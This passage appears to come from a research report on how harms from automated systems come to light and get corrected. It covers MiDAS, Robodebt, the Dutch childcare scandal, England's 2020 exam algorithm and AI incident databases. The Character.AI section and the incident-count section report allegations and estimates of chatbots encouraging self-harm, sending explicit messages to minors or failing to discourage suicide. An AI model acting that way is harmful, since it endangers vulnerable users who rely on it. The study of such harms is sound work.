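Recent experiments provide more evidence about people's concern over harms than about their support for regulation. The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested whether warnings about human extinction draw attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation, as critics of the AI debate have argued. Its three experiments, run in 2024, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

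Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either the catastrophic risks, the present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the next experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. People in every group thought present harms were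 more likely than catastrophe.

This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both, but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it does not show that newspapers, funders and regulators can attend to both. A newspaper has one front page, and a regulator has a limited number of inspectors. Participants also answered questions about supporting AI policy and signing a petition for responsible AI, but the article's main results concern only how people rated the risks.

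Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that people become more concerned when it threatens something in their own lives, such as a job, a relationship or their mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them an incentive to find out which messages work but also an interest in finding that some do.

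Stories may help people recognise harms they would otherwise overlook. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read stories about medical AI, others read and discussed them, and a control group did neither. Everyone then listed possible harms, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. The control group mostly named damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Only those who had discussed a story mentioned cultural or political harms.

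The researchers measured this variety by entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. Entropy was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for readers and 3.70 for those who also discussed the stories, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types (2 raised to the power of each figure). Variety matters for diffuse harm because people can't report it unless they recognise it as harm. But the participants were imagining what might happen, and a person who can imagine a biased diagnosis may still not notice one.

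The evidence that information changes support for regulation is thinner and mostly comes from surveys. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. The survey included an experiment, but it varied the design of the rules, not what people knew about harm, so it can't show that learning about a harm increases support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who took an interest in AI and looked for information knew more about EU rules, but this knowledge did not translate directly into support for the rules. Whether people thought existing rules went far enough predicted their support much better.

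Reassurance also seems to have a limited effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which Kleizen and colleagues told people about the ethical safeguards of government AI projects. The information did little to change trust or support, which depended more on people's existing views of government, privacy and AI. General statements about safeguards are quite unlike a report of a specific injury, but the result suggests that governments may not win the public over by publishing a list of principles.

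### Exposure and action

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the information about harm. People usually don't see such information when harm is diffuse. The readers of the hiring story knew that a company had turned women away, that an audit had confirmed it and that a particular algorithm was responsible, while a real applicant would know only that she did not get the job.

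As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 in every 100 people hear about discrimination by a manager and only 5 in every 100 hear about the same discrimination by software. If those who hear react as strongly as the Americans in the main test, total outrage is 50 × 73 = 3,650 points for the manager and 5 × 61 = 305 for the software. Even if people were as angry at the software as at the manager, its total would be only 5 × 73 = 365, so nearly all of the difference comes from how many people heard about the discrimination.

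Participants also only had to move a slider or tick a box, whereas complaining would have taken time and perhaps led to an argument with an employer. The research on named victims shows that it is risky to infer behaviour from feelings, because details that made people sadder did not make them give more. The experiments also do not show how long a reaction lasts. In the polls on Afghanistan, the effect of a combat death was already weaker after a day.

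A benefits agency could learn more by varying its own letters. It could tell half of the people whose payments it stops that software flagged their case, tell the other half only that their payment has stopped, and count the appeals from each group. The agency would know who received the information, and it would measure complaints instead of opinions. The experiment would still miss people who never get a letter. To study them, researchers have to look at harms that occurred outside experiments, and at the campaigns that persuaded organisations to withdraw an algorithm.

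## Case histories of harmful automated systems

In August 2020 the British government withdrew an exam-grading algorithm four days after students in England received their results. The Australian government used an automated system to send unlawful debt notices to benefit claimants for about four years before it stopped. Both systems affected many people, so the number of victims cannot explain why one was stopped so much sooner. Three more cases, from Michigan, the Netherlands and the American chatbot industry, help to test other explanations. The relevant factors in each are how badly the system hurt people, whether they knew software was involved, whether they could find one another, what made the harm public, and how long suspension and redress took.

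### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide which claimants had committed fraud. Redden and colleagues explain one of its faults. Claimants reported their earnings every week, but the wage data covered a whole quarter, so MiDAS spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. For example, a woman might earn $1,300 a week for four weeks, lose her job, and truthfully report no earnings for the other nine weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would average her $5,200 to $400 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $400 in every week she claimed benefits.

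MiDAS then sent a notice to the claimant's account with the agency. People who had found work had little reason to check that account. If no reply came within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding and demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the sum. No other state charged a penalty of more than one and a half times the sum. After a 30-day appeal period, the agency could take wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 were handled entirely without human review.

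Even claimants who read their letters could easily miss software's role. The fraud findings carried the agency director's name under the words "authorized by", according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court also concluded that the questionnaires did not give people proper notice that the agency suspected them of fraud.

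Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he owed $19,910. He appealed online in time, but the hearings office sent the matter back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September, after reviewing what he had submitted, the agency decided that he had been eligible all along and returned the money. This account comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

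The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from the first review by Michigan's unemployment agency, carried out with the US Department of Labor. Redden and colleagues wrongly attribute the figure to the state auditor. The review found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller review covered 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for findings that nobody had appealed.

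| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Findings that involved an investigator were reversed less often, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44% is weak support for human review. A reversal meant only that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. The agency said that most people whose findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The figures therefore measure false accusations of fraud better than they measure how many people owed nothing.

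Accounts differ on why the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Lawyers had filed a federal suit in April, and Redden and colleagues point out that the state's answer was due in mid-August. In May, advisers who had been helping claimants wrote to the US Department of Labor. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the backlog of appeals awaiting a judge had peaked at more than 26,000 in April. The agency's director testified that she acted because her staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. All of this happened within a few months, and, as with HMRC's child benefit letters, nobody can separate the effects.

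The state auditor's reports came out in 2016, after the automatic findings had ended. In one of them, covered by FOX 17 (2016), the auditor said that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. By then the station had spent a year broadcasting stories about innocent people whom the agency had fined tens of thousands of dollars. Viewers who had received letters from the agency could learn from these stories that their own letters were not isolated mistakes.

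### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpayments from people on benefits, averaged earnings in much the same way, but across a whole year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the social services minister proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, and it began as a pilot that year. Officials had previously looked into each mismatch between reported earnings and tax records. Redden and colleagues explain that from 2016 the system sent out debt notices automatically, and the number rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

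People who received a notice had 21 days to correct it, sometimes with paperwork from seven years earlier. Some notices went to old addresses or online accounts people no longer used, so they first heard about the debt from a debt collector. Mortgage Business reported that finance minister Katy Gallagher later spoke of more than 500,000 victims.

No single error rate describes the scheme. One advice organisation found that a quarter of the notices it investigated were wrong, but that share may not apply to all notices, because people usually seek advice when they suspect a mistake. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the Royal Commission's final report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act. Calculating a debt by averaging was therefore unlawful even when the result was correct.

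Robodebt shows that harm can continue after it has been detected, attributed and publicised, all of which had happened by 2017. Victims and activists set up a campaign called Not My Debt, whose website let people compare their experiences, and newspapers covered the story widely. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the national audit office and a Senate committee all reported on the scheme. The government kept it going until November 2019, when Victoria Legal Aid, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, won a Federal Court ruling that the scheme was unlawful.

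### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefit and ordered them to repay everything they had received. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that the smallest mistakes could lead to this, and DutchNews (2023) gives the example of sending in a supporting document late.

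For part of this time, the office used an algorithm to score claims for fraud risk. The office treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate cheats. It is unclear how much of the harm was due to the algorithm. The software helped choose whom to investigate, but people set the policy of demanding full repayment, which would also have ruined families that officials had selected by hand.

DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother, Gerda, whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When she and her husband fell behind, the penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. The article also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the other DutchNews article from that month puts the number at over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children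 would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

The scandal brought down Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet in January 2021. A parliamentary committee of government and opposition members then examined three decades of anti-fraud policy. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), takes its title from the conclusion that the state had been blind to people and to justice. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the committee found that the hunt for fraud had gone on for years largely unnoticed because the political climate had become so harsh.

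### Warnings inside the agencies

Some people knew or suspected that these systems were going wrong long before the systems stopped. The Michigan case offers the most detail because the claimants' lawyers questioned officials under oath. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had advised against the decision rules MiDAS used to find fraud, and that his advice "went unheeded". The record is unclear about whether he gave it to Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor. Moffet-Massey said she had been unaware of any real problems despite the bad press. Both were defendants with reason to shift blame, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan did not decide whom to believe.

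The agency had also divided the work so that few people saw a case from beginning to end. The head of the unit that collected overpayments spent much of her time on the phone with claimants, but she could not stop a collection. When callers wanted to dispute the decision itself, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy forbade transferring them. Another manager prepared files on bankrupt claimants for the state's lawyers and did not know that a computer had been deciding the fraud cases.

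In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor warned Moffet-Massey that an automated system may not make fraud findings. She disputed this, replying that her staff had spent "countless hours" with the rules and found no such limit. The agency had already switched the feature off by the time she replied. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations.

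The New Daily (2023) reported evidence to the Royal Commission that Australian public servants ignored serious questions and advice about whether Robodebt was legal. Dutch parents could take their complaints to court, where a judge might have noticed many similar cases, but NL Times reports that the judiciary did not protect them and that the committee also criticised the cabinet and parliament. These warnings reached people with authority but failed because those people trusted the system, thought it was legal, or had publicly committed to it.

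### England's exam grades

The pandemic prevented students in England from sitting their exams in the summer of 2020. Teachers submitted a grade for each student, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted the grades with an algorithm. Ofqual argued that leaving the grades unadjusted would undermine confidence in the results.

Students received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August. Research Professional News reported that the algorithm had lowered 35.6% of the teachers' grades by one grade, 3.3% by two, and 0.2% by three or more. It had raised just over 2%. AACRAO, an association of American university registrars, puts the number of teacher assessments at 700,000, so the algorithm lowered about 274,000 grades, some 1,400 of them by three grades or more.

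A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Nobody had sat the exams, so there was no true result to check it against, and the share of top grades reached a record even after the cuts. But every student could compare the official grade with the one their teacher had submitted, while claimants in Michigan had no similar second assessment.

The victims were also concentrated. If the algorithm had lowered each grade independently, a student taking three A-levels would have had a 77% chance of having at least one grade lowered (1 − 0.609³). The true share was probably smaller, because some schools and students lost more than others, but many classes must have had a large group of affected students who already knew each other. MiDAS led to accusations against about 50,000 people over almost two years in a state of 10 million, or one resident in 200, so a typical victim there might not have known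 another.

Public warnings beforehand had not changed the plan. HEPI, a higher education think tank, complained in *A-Levels 2020* (2020) that students could appeal only on narrow grounds. Three days before results day, Ofqual said in *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020) that the press was wrong to talk of downgrading. On results day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the grades "robust".

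Four days later the UK government abandoned the algorithm. It said in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* that the process had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and that students would get their teachers' grades. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, added that the regulator wanted to reduce stress and free head teachers to reopen schools. Another reason to hurry was that younger students' GCSE results were due later that week, and keeping the algorithm would have risked a second round of protests.

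Ofqual made the reaction easier by publishing its own figures. Its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) notes that it released analyses of the calculated grades on results day. Reporters therefore had a national count within hours, while the people MiDAS had accused waited until 2017 for a comparable count.

### Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had been struggling with his mental health, took his own life in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, the company behind a chatbot he had used, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case is relevant here because one severe harm to one named person produced a quick response. However, a chatbot is not an automated decision system in the usual sense, since it does not grant or refuse anything.

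Other families also sued, alleging that Character.AI's chatbot encouraged their children to hurt themselves, sent them sexually explicit messages and did not discourage suicide (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Axios, 2026). In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle, but they did not disclose the terms or admit liability (Nolan, 2026).

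As a result, no court has decided whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. It is established that the children died, that their parents blamed the product in court and before Congress, and that the company changed it. Character.AI barred users under 18 in October 2025, a year after Garcia's suit and less than two years after her son's death.

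The harm was easier to trace to the chatbot here than it is when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because a family that gains access to a child's account can read the conversations. The family can then quote them in a complaint, and reporters can quote the complaint. The parents were also willing to speak publicly, which few people accused of benefit fraud would want to do.

Legislators responded before any trial. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to have a way of responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement and also makes operators remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software, at least every three hours. It lets people sue if a breach injures them. Legislators did not need proof that a chatbot had caused a particular death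 to pass either law. OpenAI and Meta face similar lawsuits, according to Axios, and campaigners have asked Congress for stricter rules.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Scale | Victims knew of the system? | Could they find each other? | What made it public | First harm to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 49,910 people accused | Seldom at first | Slowly | Lawsuits, advisers, local television | 22 months |
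| Robodebt | Over 500,000 people | Often, from 2017 | Yes, online | Campaigners, press, official reports | About 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands of parents | Probably not | Slowly | Inquiries, after years with little notice | Up to 15 years |
| Exam grades | About 274,000 grades lowered | Yes | Yes, at once | Results day | 4 days |
| Character.AI | Several families | Yes | Through lawsuits | Lawsuits, testimony to Congress | 1 to 2 years |

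The exam grades are the outlier in the table. Michigan ended MiDAS's automatic findings about as quickly as Character.AI barred minors, but the case is usually described as one of official delay because compensation took much longer. The Dutch figure is a maximum because it is measured from the first wrongful demands in 2004, when an algorithm may not yet have been involved.

Getting their results at the same time seems to have helped the students more than knowing about the algorithm did. They all had the same complaint on the same morning and wanted the same remedy. Australians knew about Robodebt too, but its notices arrived over several years, and each recipient had to work out whether their own debt was real.

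### Other explanations

Perhaps the students mattered more to politicians. In the three slow cases, governments had accused people on benefits of cheating. The Royal Commissioner wrote that welfare fraud was minuscule but that attacking claimants was "easy populism" (quoted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). In the Dutch case, critics accused officials of deliberately targeting families from ethnic minorities. A-level students came from every kind of family, including those of ministers' own voters, although AACRAO reports that the algorithm harmed disadvantaged pupils most.

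HMRC's child benefit programme somewhat weakens this explanation. The families it affected were also claimants under suspicion, yet HMRC stopped opening new enquiries after about three months. But Child Benefit goes to families on a wide range of incomes, so these claimants may have had more sympathy than the unemployed. Social standing and visibility are also hard to separate, because people who fear being called cheats are less likely to tell a reporter about their letter.

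Legal help mattered in Michigan and Australia. Lawyers turned individual complaints into a claim about a whole system, and in Australia they succeeded in court where three official reports had failed. The students did not need a lawyer to win. Dutch parents who reached a court got little from it, so access to a judge is not enough if the judge defers to the agency.

Some governments had a financial reason to resist reversal. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Robodebt was a budget measure, and ending it meant repaying hundreds of millions of dollars. In England, the government had nothing to refund, and universities bore much of the cost of the reversal because they had to find places for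 students who now met their offers. This explanation fits the order of the cases well, although Michigan stopped its automatic findings while the money was still coming in.

The severity of a harm poorly explains how quickly the system behind it is corrected. One teenager's death led to lawsuits and then a product change, and the robotaxi company Cruise took its driverless cars off the road within weeks of a serious crash in 2023. But the quickest correction followed a harm that killed nobody, while Robodebt, which Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links to suicides, ran for years. A death may create pressure only when people can quickly connect it to a particular system.

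Elections do not explain when governments stopped these systems. The British government won a large majority eight months before it abandoned the exam algorithm. Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 with Robodebt still running and ended the scheme six months later, after the court case. The Dutch cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election, in which Rutte's party again won the most seats.

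A change of government affected who investigated Robodebt. The Royal Commission began in August 2022, three months after Labor came to power. Labor had criticised Robodebt in opposition. The New Daily reports that the opposition leader called the timing of the commission's final report political because a by-election was approaching. The reporting date had been set before the resignation that caused the by-election.

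Five cases cannot show how much each of these explanations contributed, because there are at least as many explanations as cases and the cases differ in almost every respect. The sample also favors visible harm, since every case ended in a correction. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that more victims do not always bring a faster correction. Robodebt had about ten times as many victims as MiDAS and took twice as long to stop.

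### Redress by 2026

The students had their new grades within days, but in February 2019 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still looking for roughly 500 people owed refunds. It had by then refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 others, an average of about $520 each, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The agency had begun the wider review of old cases only after a congressman, Sander Levin, pressed for it, according to its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A month later it settled the federal lawsuit. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the deal formalised changes it had already made in August 2015.

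Compensation for the damage itself, such as bankruptcy or a lost home, took much longer. The agency argued that Bauserman and two other claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month limit began when the agency first took someone's money, which meant Bauserman and one of the others had sued in time. The starting point matters when many people never saw the original notice. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy existed.

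Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, less than a tenth of the number who had received refunds. That is roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Claims against individual officials were less successful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled that Geskey and Moffet-Massey had not violated any clearly established law in the cases of the four remaining claimants.

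In the Netherlands, money could not repair the worst of the harm. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help with children whom the courts had removed. DutchNews reports that 30 of the families had obtained longer visits and that in 23 cases the children had come home.

Australia's government announced in May 2020 that it would repay A$721 million, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised the next month. A class action settlement in November brought the total to A$1.2 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 but kept one chapter secret because the chapter recommended criminal and civil investigations of politicians and public servants. The government released that chapter nearly two and a half years later, and according to Canberra Daily all the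 recommended investigations have ended.

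## Databases of AI incidents and studies of withdrawn systems

Five case histories are too few to show what usually makes an organisation give up a harmful system. Some researchers have compiled lists of withdrawn systems and looked for common causes, while others have analysed databases of thousands of reported AI incidents. These collections are much larger, but they include only cases that became public.

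### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

Redden and colleagues found their 61 cancelled or paused government projects by asking experts in several countries and by searching news stories, official documents and organisations' websites. Of these projects, 33 were in North America and 32 were in policing or the law. In half of those 32, government agencies decided to stop using facial recognition. The table lists the most common factors behind the cancellations.

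| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Most cancellations had more than one cause. With the rarer factors included, there are 147 mentions of a factor, or about 2.4 per system, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which one was decisive. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common, which suggests that agencies often drop a system because it does not work. But an agency under attack may also find it easier to say that its software performed poorly than to admit that it hurt people. Nine of the 19 cases counted as "legal action" were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive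 policing, passed after years of campaigning.

Governments had already put 31 of the 61 systems into use before stopping them. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cases (55%), and an official review or legal challenge in 18. Coverage played a part in 7 of the other 30 cases (23%), in which governments banned systems in advance or dropped them during development or testing. One possible reason for the difference is that reporters can interview the victims of a system in use. Agencies may also need more pressure to abandon something they have already paid for.

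In many cases, journalists revealed a system that few people had known about. Press reports that Canadian police could use Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, led the country's privacy commissioners to investigate, and in 2020 the company said it would stop offering the service there. The commissioners did not have to wait for voters to demand an investigation. With less publicity, the German state of Baden-Württemberg asked independent outsiders to evaluate a predictive policing system during a trial, and their findings informed its decision to drop the system.

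Redden and colleagues did not compare the withdrawn systems with systems that governments kept. If reporters also criticised half of the systems that were kept, critical coverage would do little to explain why the others were withdrawn. The press often criticised Robodebt in 2017, and the Australian government ran it for two more years.

### Campaigns that succeeded and campaigns that failed

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, included failures. They studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, 24 of which had succeeded. They counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. From the timelines of these cases they identified six phases:

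1. **Discovery.** Outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence by testing the system or requesting documents about it.
3. **Dissemination.** They take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers the criticism, denies it or ignores it.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or a court or legislature settles the matter.
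6. **Death.** The owner winds the system down and may or may not make amends.

A campaign can skip or repeat phases. It can succeed by worrying the owner or one powerful official, whatever most voters think, so a change in public opinion is not one of the phases.

After withdrawing a system, most owners left its past decisions in place, including rejected job applications and closed child welfare cases. A withdrawn system can also remain in use elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crime would occur, the company that made it changed its name to Geolitica and still had contracts with other American cities.

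The timelines vary widely. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity, gave her advice on losing weight. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation, and the charity announced Tessa's closure two days after the post. In Pittsburgh, a predictive policing trial ran for 20 months before the public learned of it from a research paper in October 2018. The city did not say the trial was over until June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd.

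Takaful, an algorithm that helps decide which poor families in Jordan receive cash, was still running when Johnson and colleagues published their study, a year after Human Rights Watch had criticised the algorithm in a widely covered report. But before that report came out, Jordan's welfare agency had already stopped using the algorithm to set payments, after complaints that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing, and used it only to decide who was eligible.

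Owners tended to reply sooner when many people had seen the criticism. Zoom users with darker skin complained on Twitter that the company's virtual backgrounds worked badly for them, but Zoom did not respond until one of the posts went viral. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on a tool for predicting child maltreatment and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools. US Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department immediately after the story to ask about racial bias, and the department may have been responding mainly to him.

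Johnson and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing case histories, without a statistical test, and the fast and slow cases also differed in ways other than visibility. Products that people chose to use were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. A charity can switch off a chatbot quickly, but a state that abandons its method for allocating home care needs a replacement immediately.

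Going to court took much longer. In Idaho, an algorithm cut the home care budgets of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for those with low incomes. Their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, roughly a year's work for one person, before reaching a settlement that protected the original budgets. In a similar case in Arkansas, the state had to pay $460,000 to three people, but hundreds of others who had lost care received no compensation.

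All the systems in the study that courts or regulators ended took far longer to shut down, often several years. Campaigners usually go to court after an owner has refused to give way, so courts probably decide the hardest cases, and the longer time does not mean that litigation is a worse tactic.

### How an incident enters a database

The three main public databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three depend heavily on news coverage.

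Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each of the first two databases to see how they worked. Submission is voluntary and open to anyone, and editors review incidents before publishing them. In May 2024, four named people had submitted almost half of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. With so few regular contributors, a database's coverage can change when one of them changes jobs or becomes interested in a new subject. The Guardian had supplied more of the AI Incident Database's reports than any other outlet. Of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 47% were in the United States.

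The OECD's monitor finds its cases by taking groups of related articles from a news service and using a language model to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,312 hazards in addition to the incidents. The software compares articles within a four-day period, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident may appear as a new event. It also lets in general stories about a trend or a possible danger.

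The table takes Mengesha and colleagues' six filters in turn, with examples of harms that would tend to pass or fail each one.

| Filter | Likely to pass | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | A car crash | A few points off thousands of credit scores |
| Attribution: someone recognises AI as a cause | A chatbot's racist reply | A fraud finding issued in an official's name |
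| Recording: a record exists and survives | A death that the police investigate | Bias in a model that the lender replaced before anyone measured it |
| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A screenshot that spreads online | A terrorism case that officials keep secret |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | A story in a large English-language newspaper | A story in a small paper in another language |
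| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | One harmful event on a known date | Growing dependence on a chatbot over several months |

Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to get through all six. Discrimination cases that reach a court are moderately likely to, because they leave good records but someone first has to establish that an algorithm was responsible.

Modest differences at each filter compound into a large difference overall. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a slow one has a 30% chance, about 53% of the dramatic harms enter the database (0.9⁶) but only 0.07% of the slow ones (0.3⁶). Dramatic harms are three times as likely to pass any one filter, but 729 times as likely to pass all six.

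### What a rising count means

The number of entries about a type of harm depends on three quantities:

entries = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The table starts with an invented system that produces 20 entries in its first year. The number of entries triples in each of four possible second years, for a different reason each time.

| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Entries |
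|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| More use | 30 million | 1 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| More harm per use | 10 million | 3 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Safer, but far more use | 60 million | 0.5 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

A regulator who saw only the last column could not tell these cases apart, though they call for different responses. If harm per use has tripled, something has probably gone wrong with the system, but if only reporting has increased, the public is better informed and harm has not increased.

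Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the number of harmful conversations from their rate in American conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. This was an increase of about two-thirds, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

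Over the same period, matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77, far more than the estimated harm did. Most were duplicates, general stories or reports of lawsuits. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Anyone relying on the raw count would have concluded that chatbots were rapidly becoming more dangerous.

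The estimates of harm are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. They may also be too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations and the estimates apply those rates to all conversations about self-harm. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

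### Who responds to a reported incident

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted it to work like the records of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from the organisations involved, in the hope of collecting details that news stories leave out. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined these tags across 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents, but only five met the database's definition of a public statement by a responsible developer or operator. The others mostly contained quotes given to journalists or the reactions of victims, lawmakers and other outsiders.

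Even the five official statements gave little detail. For example, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release, the company published a blog post about learning from the experience but did not explain what it would do differently.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents were no more likely to draw a response when the responsible organisation was known. Their percentages imply that about 4% of incidents had a tagged response when a single known organisation had developed and operated the system, compared with about 15% when the developer and operator were both unknown. Deepfakes, which were involved in 80% of the incidents with no known culprit, may help explain the difference. An unknown developer can't issue a statement, so the responses in those cases came from other people. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in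 New Jersey, for example, parents organised, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill, although nobody had recovered the images. The victims all attended one school and their parents could meet, as could the families of the British students who protested against their exam grades.

Incidents in which a government's system had harmed the public had hardly any tagged responses, even when the police had arrested the wrong person. Detroit was an exception, as its police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. But an incident without a tag may still have had a response that no contributor submitted. Richards and colleagues spoke to a frequent contributor who stopped looking for more articles about an incident when the articles added nothing new or time ran out.

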